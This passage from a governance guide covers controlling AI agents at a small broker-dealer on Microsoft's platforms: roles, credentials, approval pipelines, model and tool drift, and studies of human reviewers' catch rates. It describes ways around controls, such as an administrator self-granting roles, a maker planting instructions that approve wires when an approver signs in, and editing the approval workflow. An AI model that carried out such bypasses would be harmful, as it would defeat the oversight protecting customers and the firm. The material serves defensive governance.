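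An administrator can route everyone, or only the members of a chosen group, to personal environments. But as Pentyala (2025) points out, makers receive an administrator role in their personal environments. At the example firm, the analyst would become the administrator of the environment where they build. That does little harm while the agent is a draft with no connection to anything important, but routing does not stop the analyst from connecting it to the bank.

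The firm therefore needs a tenant-wide data policy, which also applies automatically to any environment created later. Before anyone reviews the wire agent, the firm should move it to a shared development environment where the analyst is only a maker. Routing also costs money, because people need premium licences to run what they build in these environments. A 40-person firm with two makers could route only those two and restrict connectors heavily in the default environment.

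### Whose credentials the agent uses

When a maker connects an agent to another system, the agent can sign in with the maker's credentials or the user's. Copilot Studio allows both by default, so an agent built by an analyst can sign in to the customer database with that analyst's login, whoever is using the agent.

Administrators can stop makers from using their own credentials for agents in one environment or a group of environments. Microsoft warns that the change takes effect immediately for existing and new agents. Users then have to sign in with their own accounts, so an agent can open a customer's file only if the user's account allows it.

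The block also makes background agents fail, because they have no user to sign in. The example firm's reply agent would stop working when the firm turned on the block. Replacing the analyst's login with an API key (a password for software) would not help, because the block covers every kind of stored credential. The firm would have to leave the block off in the reply agent's environment and check for itself that the agent uses a service account with few permissions.

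Microsoft scheduled this control for general availability on 25 August 2026, with the block off by default, according to the IT company itelio's copy of the notice. A related feature would detect agents that rely on a maker's credentials and prevent makers from sharing or publishing those agents. On 1 July, Microsoft (2026) listed that feature on its roadmap as in development, with release planned for September.

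Using the user's credentials creates a different problem, because the maker still writes the agent's instructions. Suppose a dishonest analyst makes an agent with a connector that can approve wires, and instructs it to approve a waiting wire whenever the finance manager signs in. The manager, who can approve wires at the bank, asks the agent about yesterday's payments and signs in when prompted. The bank's records would show that she approved the wire, although she only asked a question. The firm should not let approvers use any agent that could use their power to approve.

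### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, the directory where a company keeps its logins, can give each agent its own identity through a service called Agent ID. The firm can then assign people to that identity as owners, sponsors or managers. The person the example firm calls the owner is the sponsor in Entra, where "owner" means a technical administrator.

| Entra role | Is one required? | What the person can do | Who holds it at the example firm |
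|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | Change the identity's settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, and disable, restore or permanently delete it | IT manager |
| Sponsor | Yes | Disable or temporarily delete the identity, change its sponsors, and request access for it | Head of operations |
| Manager | No | Request access for the user account that some agents have | Nobody |

Microsoft requires each new agent identity to have a sponsor, who is accountable for it. If an employee creates the identity through an application and names no sponsor, that employee usually becomes the sponsor. At the example firm, the analyst could become accountable for the wire agent because nobody filled in the sponsor field. An Entra owner can also replace the sponsors, so the head of operations should check from time to time that they are still listed as a sponsor.

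Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who can restart an agent. One passage says sponsors can enable an identity, but another says owners can re-enable a disabled identity and sponsors cannot. The example firm wants the head of operations to decide when a stopped agent may restart, so it should test who can re-enable an identity before an emergency occurs.

These roles control the agent's login but not its instructions, so an analyst with no Entra role for the wire agent can still rewrite its instructions if they can edit it in Copilot Studio. Copilot Studio agents built before Agent ID may need to be moved to Agent ID, since Microsoft publishes a separate guide for doing so.

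The Agent ID platform, including these roles, became generally available in April 2026, according to a copy of Microsoft's release notes on devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). In June, Microsoft still labelled its step-by-step tool for creating agent identities a preview. Another preview feature notifies owners when an agent identity has been idle for 60 days and disables it after 90, according to entradiff, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A firm relying on this feature could go three months without noticing that an abandoned agent still had access to the bank.

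### The example firm's settings

An environment role covers everything in the environment, so the firm keeps its wire agent and reply agent in separate sets of environments. The table shows who holds each role in them.

| Person | Development | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Environment Maker | Basic User | No role |
| Senior associate | No role | Environment Maker, as Editor of the test copy | No role |
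| Head of compliance | No role | Basic User | No role |
| Head of operations | No role | Basic User | Basic User |
| Junior associate | No role | No role | Basic User |
| IT manager | System Administrator when needed | System Administrator when needed | Environment Maker; System Administrator when needed |
| Finance manager | No role | No role | No role |

The analyst can build the agent but has no access to the live copy. The senior associate can read and test a version whose changes are not carried into any other. The head of compliance approves releases but does not need permission to make them, and the junior associate only passes customers' requests to the agent. The finance manager approves wire transfers at the bank and has no role on the platform, so no agent there can act with her login.

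### When an administrator can grant the missing role

Suppose the analyst also covers for the IT manager during holidays, and the firm has made the analyst a Power Platform administrator for the whole tenant. The table stays the same, because it lists roles in each environment and the analyst still has none in production. It therefore shows the duties as separate, even though the analyst's tenant-wide role means they are not.

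The analyst opens the administration site, selects the production environment and then Membership, and clicks "Add me". This makes the analyst a System Administrator in that environment, able to edit and publish the wire agent. Microsoft allows this for Power Platform administrators, Dynamics 365 administrators (who manage Microsoft's business applications) and global administrators (who control the entire tenant). If the analyst gives up the role ten minutes later, the list of roles will not show the next day that the analyst held it.

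Before May 2024, these administrators automatically received the System Administrator role in every environment, according to Microsoft's *General availability of managing admin roles using Entra Privileged Identity Management announcement* (2024). The current arrangement is safer because an administrator has to take a deliberate step to get the role, and Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance service, records that step. But the record helps only if someone other than the administrator reads it.

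The firm's calculation of effective permissions therefore needs another term. Let G(p) be everything that person p could do after using their power to grant themselves roles. The effective permissions become:

E(p) = R(p) ∪ G(p) ∪ R(a₁) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)

As before, R(p) is what p can do with their existing logins, and a₁ to aₙ are the agents p can change. That list must now include every agent that p could change after taking a new role. For the holiday cover, it contains every agent in the firm.

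A check based on user groups can miss such a person. Microsoft requires firms to assign the administrator role directly to anyone who will use "Add me", but the FSI Agent Governance Framework's script counts members of groups. If the analyst holds the role directly and is not in the administrators' group, the script will report no conflict. The simplest fix is to give the holiday cover to someone who does not build agents, perhaps an outside IT company.

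### Time-limited access and access reviews

Somebody still has to administer the platform, and a firm can limit that person's access with Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM). With PIM, the IT manager is an ordinary user most of the time and activates the administrator role only for a particular job. The firm can require a colleague's approval first. Chico State's *Privileged Identity Management (PIM) Governance Requirements*, a Californian university's rules from 2024, are a strict example. Most administrators there get four hours at a time, must use a separate administrator account with a second proof of identity, and need approval from another member of staff. The system also sends a notification.

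Requiring approval protects the firm better than the four-hour time limit does, because a dishonest administrator could change an agent's instructions in two minutes. At the example firm, the head of compliance could approve each activation and ask for the reason, such as "restore the test environment". She could then compare that reason with Purview's record of what the IT manager did. This works only if the IT manager cannot change the PIM rules, so someone else has to hold the role that controls them.

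Administrator access can also outlast its time limit. If someone activates an administrator role through PIM and then clicks "Add me" to give themselves a role, Microsoft now removes the added role when the PIM period ends. According to a March 2025 version of Microsoft's instructions, firms had to remove that role by hand, so an administrator who added it before the change may still have it. Microsoft tells firms to remove old System Administrator assignments before they start using PIM.

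Periodic access reviews can find such leftovers. A reviewer confirms or removes each person's access. The FSI Agent Governance Framework recommends doing this every quarter, automatically removing access that nobody confirms, and watching for accounts that have not signed in for more than 90 days. At the example firm, the head of compliance should do the review, because the IT manager would otherwise be confirming their own access.

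In a quarterly review, the firm can find a contractor who left in March and is still a System Customizer in May, but not the analyst who was an administrator for ten minutes, because that role will already be gone. To catch the analyst, the firm needs to check the Purview record, ideally with an automatic alert to the head of compliance whenever someone clicks "Add me".

### ServiceNow's approach to administrators

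ServiceNow, a rival platform for automating office work, treats the same problem a little differently. An ordinary administrator there cannot change the rules on who may see or do what. That requires a separate role, security_admin, which has to be switched on deliberately. According to ServiceNow's *Elevate to a privileged role*, only the base system administrator can switch it on, not other users who receive the administrator role.

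Under that rule, making the analyst an extra administrator for the holidays would not let them rewrite the access rules. On Microsoft's platform, anyone with one of the three tenant-wide roles can click "Add me". ServiceNow's design reduces the number of people who pose this risk, but one login can still remove the restrictions on everyone else. A small firm may be tempted to share that login's password. If it did, the platform's records would not show who had used the login.

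On either platform, these settings control who can act, but they cannot show whether a reviewer's judgement is sound. Suppose the analyst types the wrong wire fee into the agent's instructions. The settings stop the analyst from publishing the change alone and give the senior associate a test copy to examine. The associate has the same role in the test environment whether they run 50 past customer messages through the copy and find the mistake, or glance at the first screen and approve it.

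## Approving a release and later changes

Customers of the example firm sometimes write "please send the same amount as last month". The wire agent has no access to past payments, so it passes these requests to an employee. The head of operations asks for a version that looks up the earlier wire and prepares a matching one. The analyst adds a paragraph of instructions and a connector to the firm's payment history. Before this version handles customers' money, the senior associate has to test it and the head of compliance has to approve it. The firm must also make sure it releases the version they examined.

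### From request to production

The analyst puts the agent into a "solution", a package that can move between environments, and clicks Deploy. The pipeline exports the package at that moment. According to Microsoft, the same exported copy must pass through every stage in order, and the system blocks changes to it. If the analyst edits the agent's instructions afterwards, the edit stays in development until they submit a new request.

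In a standard deployment, the pipeline uses the access of the maker who requests the release, and that maker owns the deployed agent. The analyst would then own the wire agent in production. Microsoft's *Deploy pipelines as a service principal or pipeline owner* describes delegated deployment, in which the pipeline instead acts as a service principal (Microsoft's version of a service account) or as a named employee who owns that stage of the pipeline. The analyst can then request a release without access to production.

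With delegated deployment, the change takes six steps:

1. The analyst submits the new version, and the pipeline stores a copy of the package.
2. The service account installs it in the test environment.
3. The senior associate tests it and writes up the results.
4. The analyst requests the move to production. The pipeline pauses, and an automated workflow sends the request to the head of compliance.
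5. She approves or rejects it, and the workflow passes her decision to the pipeline. If she rejects it, the deployment fails and the analyst can read her comments.
6. The service account installs the stored package in production, and the IT manager sets up user sign-in again and publishes the agent.

The firm could name the IT manager, instead of a service account, as the delegate. But the pipeline would then accept a decision only from the IT manager's login, and it could not deploy packages that use certain common sign-in connections.

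Microsoft's *Announcing pipelines delegated deployments (SPN)* says that delegated deployments require approval, "whether automated or manual", so a release could go through without a person approving it. Automatic approval is reasonable for the move into test, where a mistake does no harm, but for production it would remove the control. Anyone who can edit the approval workflow could delete the step that asks the head of compliance and have the workflow approve every request. The analyst should therefore have no permission to edit the workflow, and the head of compliance should get an alert when the IT manager edits it.

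The IT manager also has to set up the pipeline centrally. Microsoft's *Extend pipelines in Power Platform* states that firms cannot extend the personal pipelines makers create, so those pipelines cannot include this kind of approval step.

### What the reviewer should examine

The senior associate needs the new version, the last approved version and a list of the differences. The table lists the checks to make and a fault that each might reveal in this change.

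| Item | What to examine | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, with every change marked | No rule for a customer who sent two wires last month |
| Data sources | What the agent reads, and who can edit it | The payment history includes wires that the bank rejected |
| Connected tools | Every action a tool allows, including those the agent does not need | The new connector can also change saved account details |
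| Permissions | What the agent's login can reach, and who can use or edit the agent after release | The login can also read the firm's payroll |
| Test cases | Whether they include odd or misleading requests, and who chose them | The analyst wrote every case, and none involves a first-time customer |
| Failures | Each failed test, its cause and what the firm did about it | The agent doubled an amount, and the analyst deleted the test |

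The approver also has to check permissions. Microsoft's *Configure delegated deployment with a service principal* makes approvers responsible for reviewing who will receive access, because the pipeline grants it automatically once they approve the release. A maker can ask for access to the released agent in the release request. If the head of compliance reads only the test results, she could give the analyst access to the live wire agent without noticing.

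The senior associate can run the tests with Copilot Studio's evaluation tool, which runs a saved set of cases and can repeat them on a later version. The tool became generally available in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. Microsoft explains that each run uses the identity of a chosen user. If the senior associate picks an administrator's account, the agent may find records that it could not open for an ordinary employee.

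Suppose the senior associate tests the agent on 60 past requests and it gets 58 right. In the other two, the bank had rejected last month's wire, and the agent copied its amount anyway. The analyst corrects the instructions and submits a new version. The senior associate reruns all 60 cases, because the correction may have broken something that worked before. The agent passes every one.

A clean run is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent makes a mistake in a share p of real requests, and the test cases are a random sample of those requests, the chance that it passes n tests without a mistake is:

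(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that gets one request in 20 wrong has about a 5% chance of passing all 60, so an error rate that high is unlikely given this result. But an agent that gets one in 200 wrong has a 74% chance of passing. At 15 wires a day, that agent would prepare a wrong one about every 13 working days, so the finance manager still has to check each wire.

### What a bare "approved" leaves unproved

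If the firm's only record of the release is the word "approved" and a date, an examiner cannot tell which version the approver meant to approve, whether she saw the two failures, or whether she knew that the agent could now read the payment history. The examiner may not even know that a person made the decision, because the workflow submits it through the service account. The firm should therefore have the workflow save the approver's name and a link to her decision. The pipeline has a field for both.

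A useful record for this release would include the version, a one-sentence description of the change, and both test reports. It would also list the senior associate as reviewer and the head of compliance as approver, with the approver's reason for accepting any remaining fault.

The pipeline keeps a copy of each package it deploys, which shows what instructions the agent had. But the package may not contain everything that affects the agent's behaviour. According to Microsoft, an exported agent includes its instructions but may leave out knowledge sources and some conversation topics that the platform stores separately. So the record should also list the AI model's name, the tools available to the agent, and the date of each document the agent relies on.

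The firm also has to preserve this evidence. Copilot Studio keeps test results for only 89 days, according to Microsoft, so someone has to export them before then. An administrator can also schedule pipeline data to be deleted, so the firm should check that no data will be deleted before the end of its required retention period.

### Knight Capital and the missing second check

A firm can approve the right version and still fail to install it properly. This happened in the summer of 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

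Knight was preparing its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to exchanges, for a new trading programme due to start on 1 August. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

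Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring that check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

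Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old function then started on those servers too.

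The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to broker-dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have controls that reject orders above pre-set financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Firms must also review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

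Knight's capital limits could not stop orders automatically, and its router had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. The SEC also faulted Knight's lack of procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. The chief executive's certificate was defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

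According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. That seems right, since the second technician would only have had to compare eight servers. But the check would have caught only this mistake, while an automatic limit on Knight's total position would have contained the losses from many others. The example firm needs both. For wires, that means a check after each release and a cap at the bank.

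The market access rule would apply if the example firm had direct access to an exchange and let an agent send orders there. It does not cover the firm's wires. FINRA examines firms for compliance with the rule, and its *Market Access Rule* lists findings that include firms without adequate procedures for approving changes to credit limits during the trading day.

A pipeline reduces the risk that someone will forget to copy a file, but it can leave old material in place, as Knight did. By default, Power Platform's pipelines upgrade an agent without overwriting customisations in the target environment. If the IT manager had edited the wire agent in production during an emergency in March, that edit could still override the version approved in June. After each release, the head of compliance should therefore sit with the IT manager, compare the agent in production with the approved version,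 and check for leftover edits.

### Changes that bypass the pipeline

Even if the live agent matches the approved package on the day of release, its behaviour can change without a new release.

The reply agent looks up fees in a document on the firm's internal site. If an employee types $52 instead of $25, the agent will start quoting the wrong fee, even though nobody has changed the agent itself. Anyone who can edit that document has some of a maker's power, so the firm should limit who can edit it and record who those people are.

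Copilot Studio's default model changes from time to time, and Microsoft lets firms keep a retired one for only 30 days. Agents that use another supplier's model can change too. According to a notice copied in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, agents on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would move automatically to its successor from 30 May 2026. Firms had a month to test the new model beforehand and could postpone the move once, until 30 June. Microsoft also says that agents built on Anthropic's models switch to the default if someone disables those models, so an administrator can change an agent's model by accident.

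A new model may well be better overall but still handle some requests worse. When Microsoft moved a related group of agents to a new model in March 2026, it warned in a notice, copied in itelio's *Copilot extensibility*, that some behaviour might vary slightly. It also said that users would not all receive the model at the same time. Two employees could therefore have got different answers from the same agent on the same day.

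Some agents connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to AI models. According to Microsoft, if the server's operator adds or changes a tool, Copilot Studio automatically makes the new version available to the agent. Suppose the payment-history system offered only a tool for reading past wires when the senior associate reviewed it. If its supplier later adds a tool for cancelling wires, the agent may be able to use that too.

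Boomi's *Managing MCP tools*, by contrast, describes a platform that marks a changed tool as "Stale" and waits for someone to accept the update. Until then, agents using the old version may hit errors, but for a wire agent, an error that stops work is much safer than running an unreviewed tool.

An agent can call other agents, each with its own instructions. If the wire agent asked a second agent to interpret customers' dates, a change to the second agent's prompt could alter the wires without producing a new version of the wire agent. So the senior associate should list every agent that the wire agent calls, and the firm should put them through the same review.

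### When approval lapses

An approval covers a particular combination of instructions, model, tools, data and permissions. It should lapse when that combination changes in a way that could matter. The example firm could adopt these rules for its wire agent:

| Event | Does the approval lapse? | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The maker changes instructions, tools or connections | Yes | All |
| The supplier changes the model | Yes, on the day of the change | All, before the change if possible |
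| A connected server adds or alters a tool | Yes, immediately | All, plus attempts to make the agent misuse the tool |
| Someone edits a source document | Only if nobody responsible for the document accepted the edit | Those on the same subject |
| The agent's login gains access, or more people can use the agent | Yes | All, before and after the change |
| The firm returns to an earlier version | Yes, unless the approver allows it for a few days | All |
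| Six months pass with no known change | Yes | All |

The rule on access follows the FSI Agent Governance Framework, which recommends comparing test runs from before and after such changes. The rule on earlier versions applies even though the firm approved the old version once, because the pipeline restores only the old package. The model, documents and tools may have changed since then, so the firm could be running a combination that nobody has tested. Knight's attempt to go back to its old code made its losses worse for a similar reason.

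When the approval lapses, the agent should stop preparing wires until the head of compliance approves it again. Employees would have to enter the wires by hand, which the firm can manage for a few days. If the reply agent's approval lapses, the firm could let it keep drafting while a reviewer reads every reply, since stopping 400 drafts a day would leave many customers waiting.

These rules work only if the firm notices the change. The IT manager should read Microsoft's notices, but they won't cover mistakes made inside the firm, such as a colleague mistyping a fee. The firm can also run the same 60 tests every week, which Copilot Studio can now do automatically. If the agent passed all 60 last week and passes 55 this week, something has probably changed. An AI model can answer the same request differently on different days, so if only one test newly fails, the senior associate should repeat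 it several times before concluding that something has changed.

Weekly runs in the test environment will reveal a new model or a changed tool if the test and live environments share it, but not an edit made directly to the live agent. To detect such edits, the head of compliance needs an alert when the live agent changes, or a regular comparison with the approved version.

### Reviewing service accounts separately

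The service account that installs releases can change any agent in production, yet a review of staff access based on user groups may miss it. It has no manager to question its access, and no employee's departure prompts anyone to close it.

This account is also unusually powerful. Microsoft's instructions give it the System Administrator role in each environment it deploys to, because lesser roles cannot install some kinds of code. This goes against the FSI Agent Governance Framework's advice. If the wire agent's package contains no such code, a lesser role might be enough, and the firm should try one in its test environment. If no lesser role works, the firm has to accept the risk and watch the account closely.

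If the IT manager knows the service account's password, they can also bypass the time limits on their own access by signing in as the account, which gives them an administrator's power in production at any time. The account's permissions therefore count as part of the effective permissions of everyone who can use or reset its password.

In the quarterly review of service accounts, the head of compliance needs to know what each account can reach, who controls its password, when someone last changed it, and whether the firm still uses the account. She can also compare the deployment account's activity with the approval records. If the account installed four releases in production and she approved only three, the IT manager has to explain the unapproved one.

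## How often reviewers catch errors in AI work

The example firm now relies on three people to notice its agents' mistakes. The senior associate tests new versions, the junior associate reads the replies, and the finance manager checks the wires. How well this protects customers depends on their catch rates, the share of real errors each detects.

If an agent gets a share e of its outputs wrong, the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and staff correct whatever the reviewer catches, the share still wrong after review is:

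e × (1 − c)

Suppose 2% of the 400 daily replies, or eight a day, contain a mistake. A reviewer who catches 75% of the mistakes misses two a day, while one who catches 40% misses about five. A reviewer who rejected every reply would catch every mistake, so judging reviewers also requires knowing how often they reject correct replies.

### Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from programming, where researchers can plant a defect and check whether anyone found it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use an AI agent to write six short Python functions. For each person, two functions were correct, two contained an obvious mistake that made an automatic check fail, and two contained a hidden defect that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that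 the check covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove that the code was right.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) and recognised four more but failed to fix them. A reviewer who can reject a draft and leave the repair to its maker only has to recognise the fault, so the more relevant figure is perhaps 32 of 71 (45%).

The researchers also traced how far each attempt got. The table adds an equivalent from the example firm, in which a customer asks for "the same amount as last month" but the bank rejected last month's wire.

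| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 | Equivalent for the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 65 | Reads through the wire instruction |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Wonders whether last month's wire went through |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | Opens the record that shows the rejection |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | Realises that the amount may be wrong |
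| Fixed it | 26 | Rejects the wire and asks the customer |

Participants fixed the other two defects by different routes, such as reading through the code without running a test aimed at the fault.

Most of the failures happened early. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 attempts it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One function was meant to total a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

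The results also varied widely by task. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts (75%), but only one in 12 (8%) fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. The 39% is an average over six defects, and a different six could have produced a very different number. The example firm can't assume that its reviewers catch 39% of errors, or that any single rate applies to all errors, since a wrong fee may be much easier to notice than a wrong account number.

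### Confidence, time and visible failures

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had succeeded. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 misses with a rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5. On the task that only one person in 12 got right, average confidence was 4.08, compared with 4.13 overall. The finance manager's assurance that a wire is correct is therefore weak evidence that it is.

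Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. So if the junior associate reports checking less carefully than usual on Thursday, the firm should take that seriously, but it would learn little from comparing the associate's ratings with a colleague's.

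Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, since people who found a defect usually fixed it. The researchers did not compare different time limits, so the result does not show how extra time would affect the catch rate. Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judged its reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes might well reward those who miss defects.

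In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore expected people to check more carefully after an obvious failure. Overall, however, participants fixed about four in ten hidden defects whether or not they had just experienced one. The timing may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failure, but one of the 11 that came after a failure and then one correct task.

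Those groups are very small. The 24 attempts came from 12 people and the 11 from six. Two more successes among the 11 would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems about right. If the effect is real, a reviewer who finds a bad draft could return to old habits after the next good one.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

If reviewers fail because they don't know where to look, a better display of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites to complete tasks and records its steps with screenshots.

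In one study, participants ran an AI agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

The researchers then compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent that opened the right customer's file and found the right payment would also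 look reasonable, even if it then copied the wrong amount.

For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display that linked each item to the full record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the new display and half with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
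| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

A calculation from the published averages suggests that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from two right answers that they rejected with the old one. The new display helped participants find errors faster but not find more of them, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the gain in speed could be due to chance.

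The rise in confidence may come from how the researchers prepared the checklist. They wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A summary made this way repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them more convincing, which is one more reason to show the finance manager the customer's own message.

### Automation bias and its opposite

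Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, is closely related to anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice from a machine.

A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias, or because they don't know the right fee and would have missed the same mistake in a colleague's letter. To separate the two causes, a researcher could give similar reviewers the same drafts and tell only some of the reviewers that an AI wrote them.

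The distinction could matter under the EU AI Act's rule on automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must also protect fundamental rights, where there may be no settled right answer to compare a decision with. For example, whether a hiring decision was fair depends on which definition of fairness applies. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred. A firm checking wire transfers has an easier job, because the customer's request usually shows what the amount should have been.

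The largest of the finance experiments found more aversion than automation bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

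Each banker saw 12 pairs of loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The banker's reward depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had repaid. The human-resources staff chose whom to hire for a task that involved adding numbers.

One group of participants decided alone. A second group received advice from an AI that considered gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A third group received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

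Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The advice still influenced their choices. Participants somewhat favoured women without AI, but turned against women when advised by the discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men.

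Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants also gave good and bad advice about the same weight. This is more worrying for a firm that relies on human oversight, because a reviewer who does the same cannot filter out bad advice, however independent they are.

These results are more than three years old, and the AI was a conventional statistical model that showed its reasons as plus and minus signs. Bankers may react differently to the fluent paragraphs of a current AI agent. The experiment also has no catch rate, because participants were choosing between people and no choice was simply an error. The Commission's January 2025 summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override an AI and giving decision-makers data on their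 own performance, but the experiment tested neither measure.

Auditors showed a similar aversion in an experiment from before generative AI was in common use. Either a human specialist or an AI system gave them evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Their distrust of the AI made them more likely to discount its evidence than a specialist's and accept the client's figure, especially if the client had reached it through a more structured process.

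### Bankers, accountants and money-laundering alerts

Later research in finance has studied people doing work closer to their real jobs. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built a machine-learning model to advise customers on investing in personal loans, and bankers who saw its advice had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice considerably, but its average quality did not fall. This is evidence against the fear that people who can override an AI will make its work worse. But the average would be the same if the bankers had corrected some bad advice and spoiled an equal amount of good advice.

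The researchers then gave the advice to the bank's customers. Customers followed it more closely when they knew that a banker had taken part, particularly for riskier investments. They followed it just as closely when they were told that it came from the banker, with no mention of the AI. In a further online experiment, a human's involvement seemed to make people feel more comfortable, but the researchers found no evidence that people expected better advice.

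Customers gained in this case because the advice was worth following. But if they respond mainly to the presence of a banker, one who approves everything might reassure them just as much. A broker-dealer that tells customers "a member of our team has checked this reply" may therefore increase their trust without making the reply more accurate.

How accountants respond to uncertain output from generative AI appears to depend on their experience. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI-based accounting software. The software sorts transactions into categories and gives a confidence level for each choice. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants tend to step in when that confidence drops, while junior staff more often accept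 the output even when the software flags it as uncertain.

MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants who used AI finished their monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. But they tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions, which could let errors into the accounts. In the survey, 62% said they worried about errors in the AI's work, but that worry does not necessarily lead people to question a particular entry.

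This evidence comes from real work, but the firms chose whether to use the software, and those that did may already have been better run. The figures also measure speed and detail, not how often reviewers catch errors. In a plan registered in April 2025, Choi and Xie (2025, *Human + AI in Accounting*) proposed an experiment with about 300 accountants, some with AI and some without, partly to address the firms' self-selection.

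Bank staff who review money-laundering alerts do a similar job. Monitoring software flags a transaction, and an analyst either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. The catch rate is especially hard to measure because a bank seldom learns that an alert it closed was genuine. Suppose an analyst closes 95 alerts out of 100, and investigators confirm three of the remaining five. The bank knows of three genuine cases but not how many there were among the 95. It would have to reopen a random sample of the closed alerts to estimate that number. Analysts may also dismiss a genuine alert more easily because most alerts are false.

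### Conditions that change the catch rate

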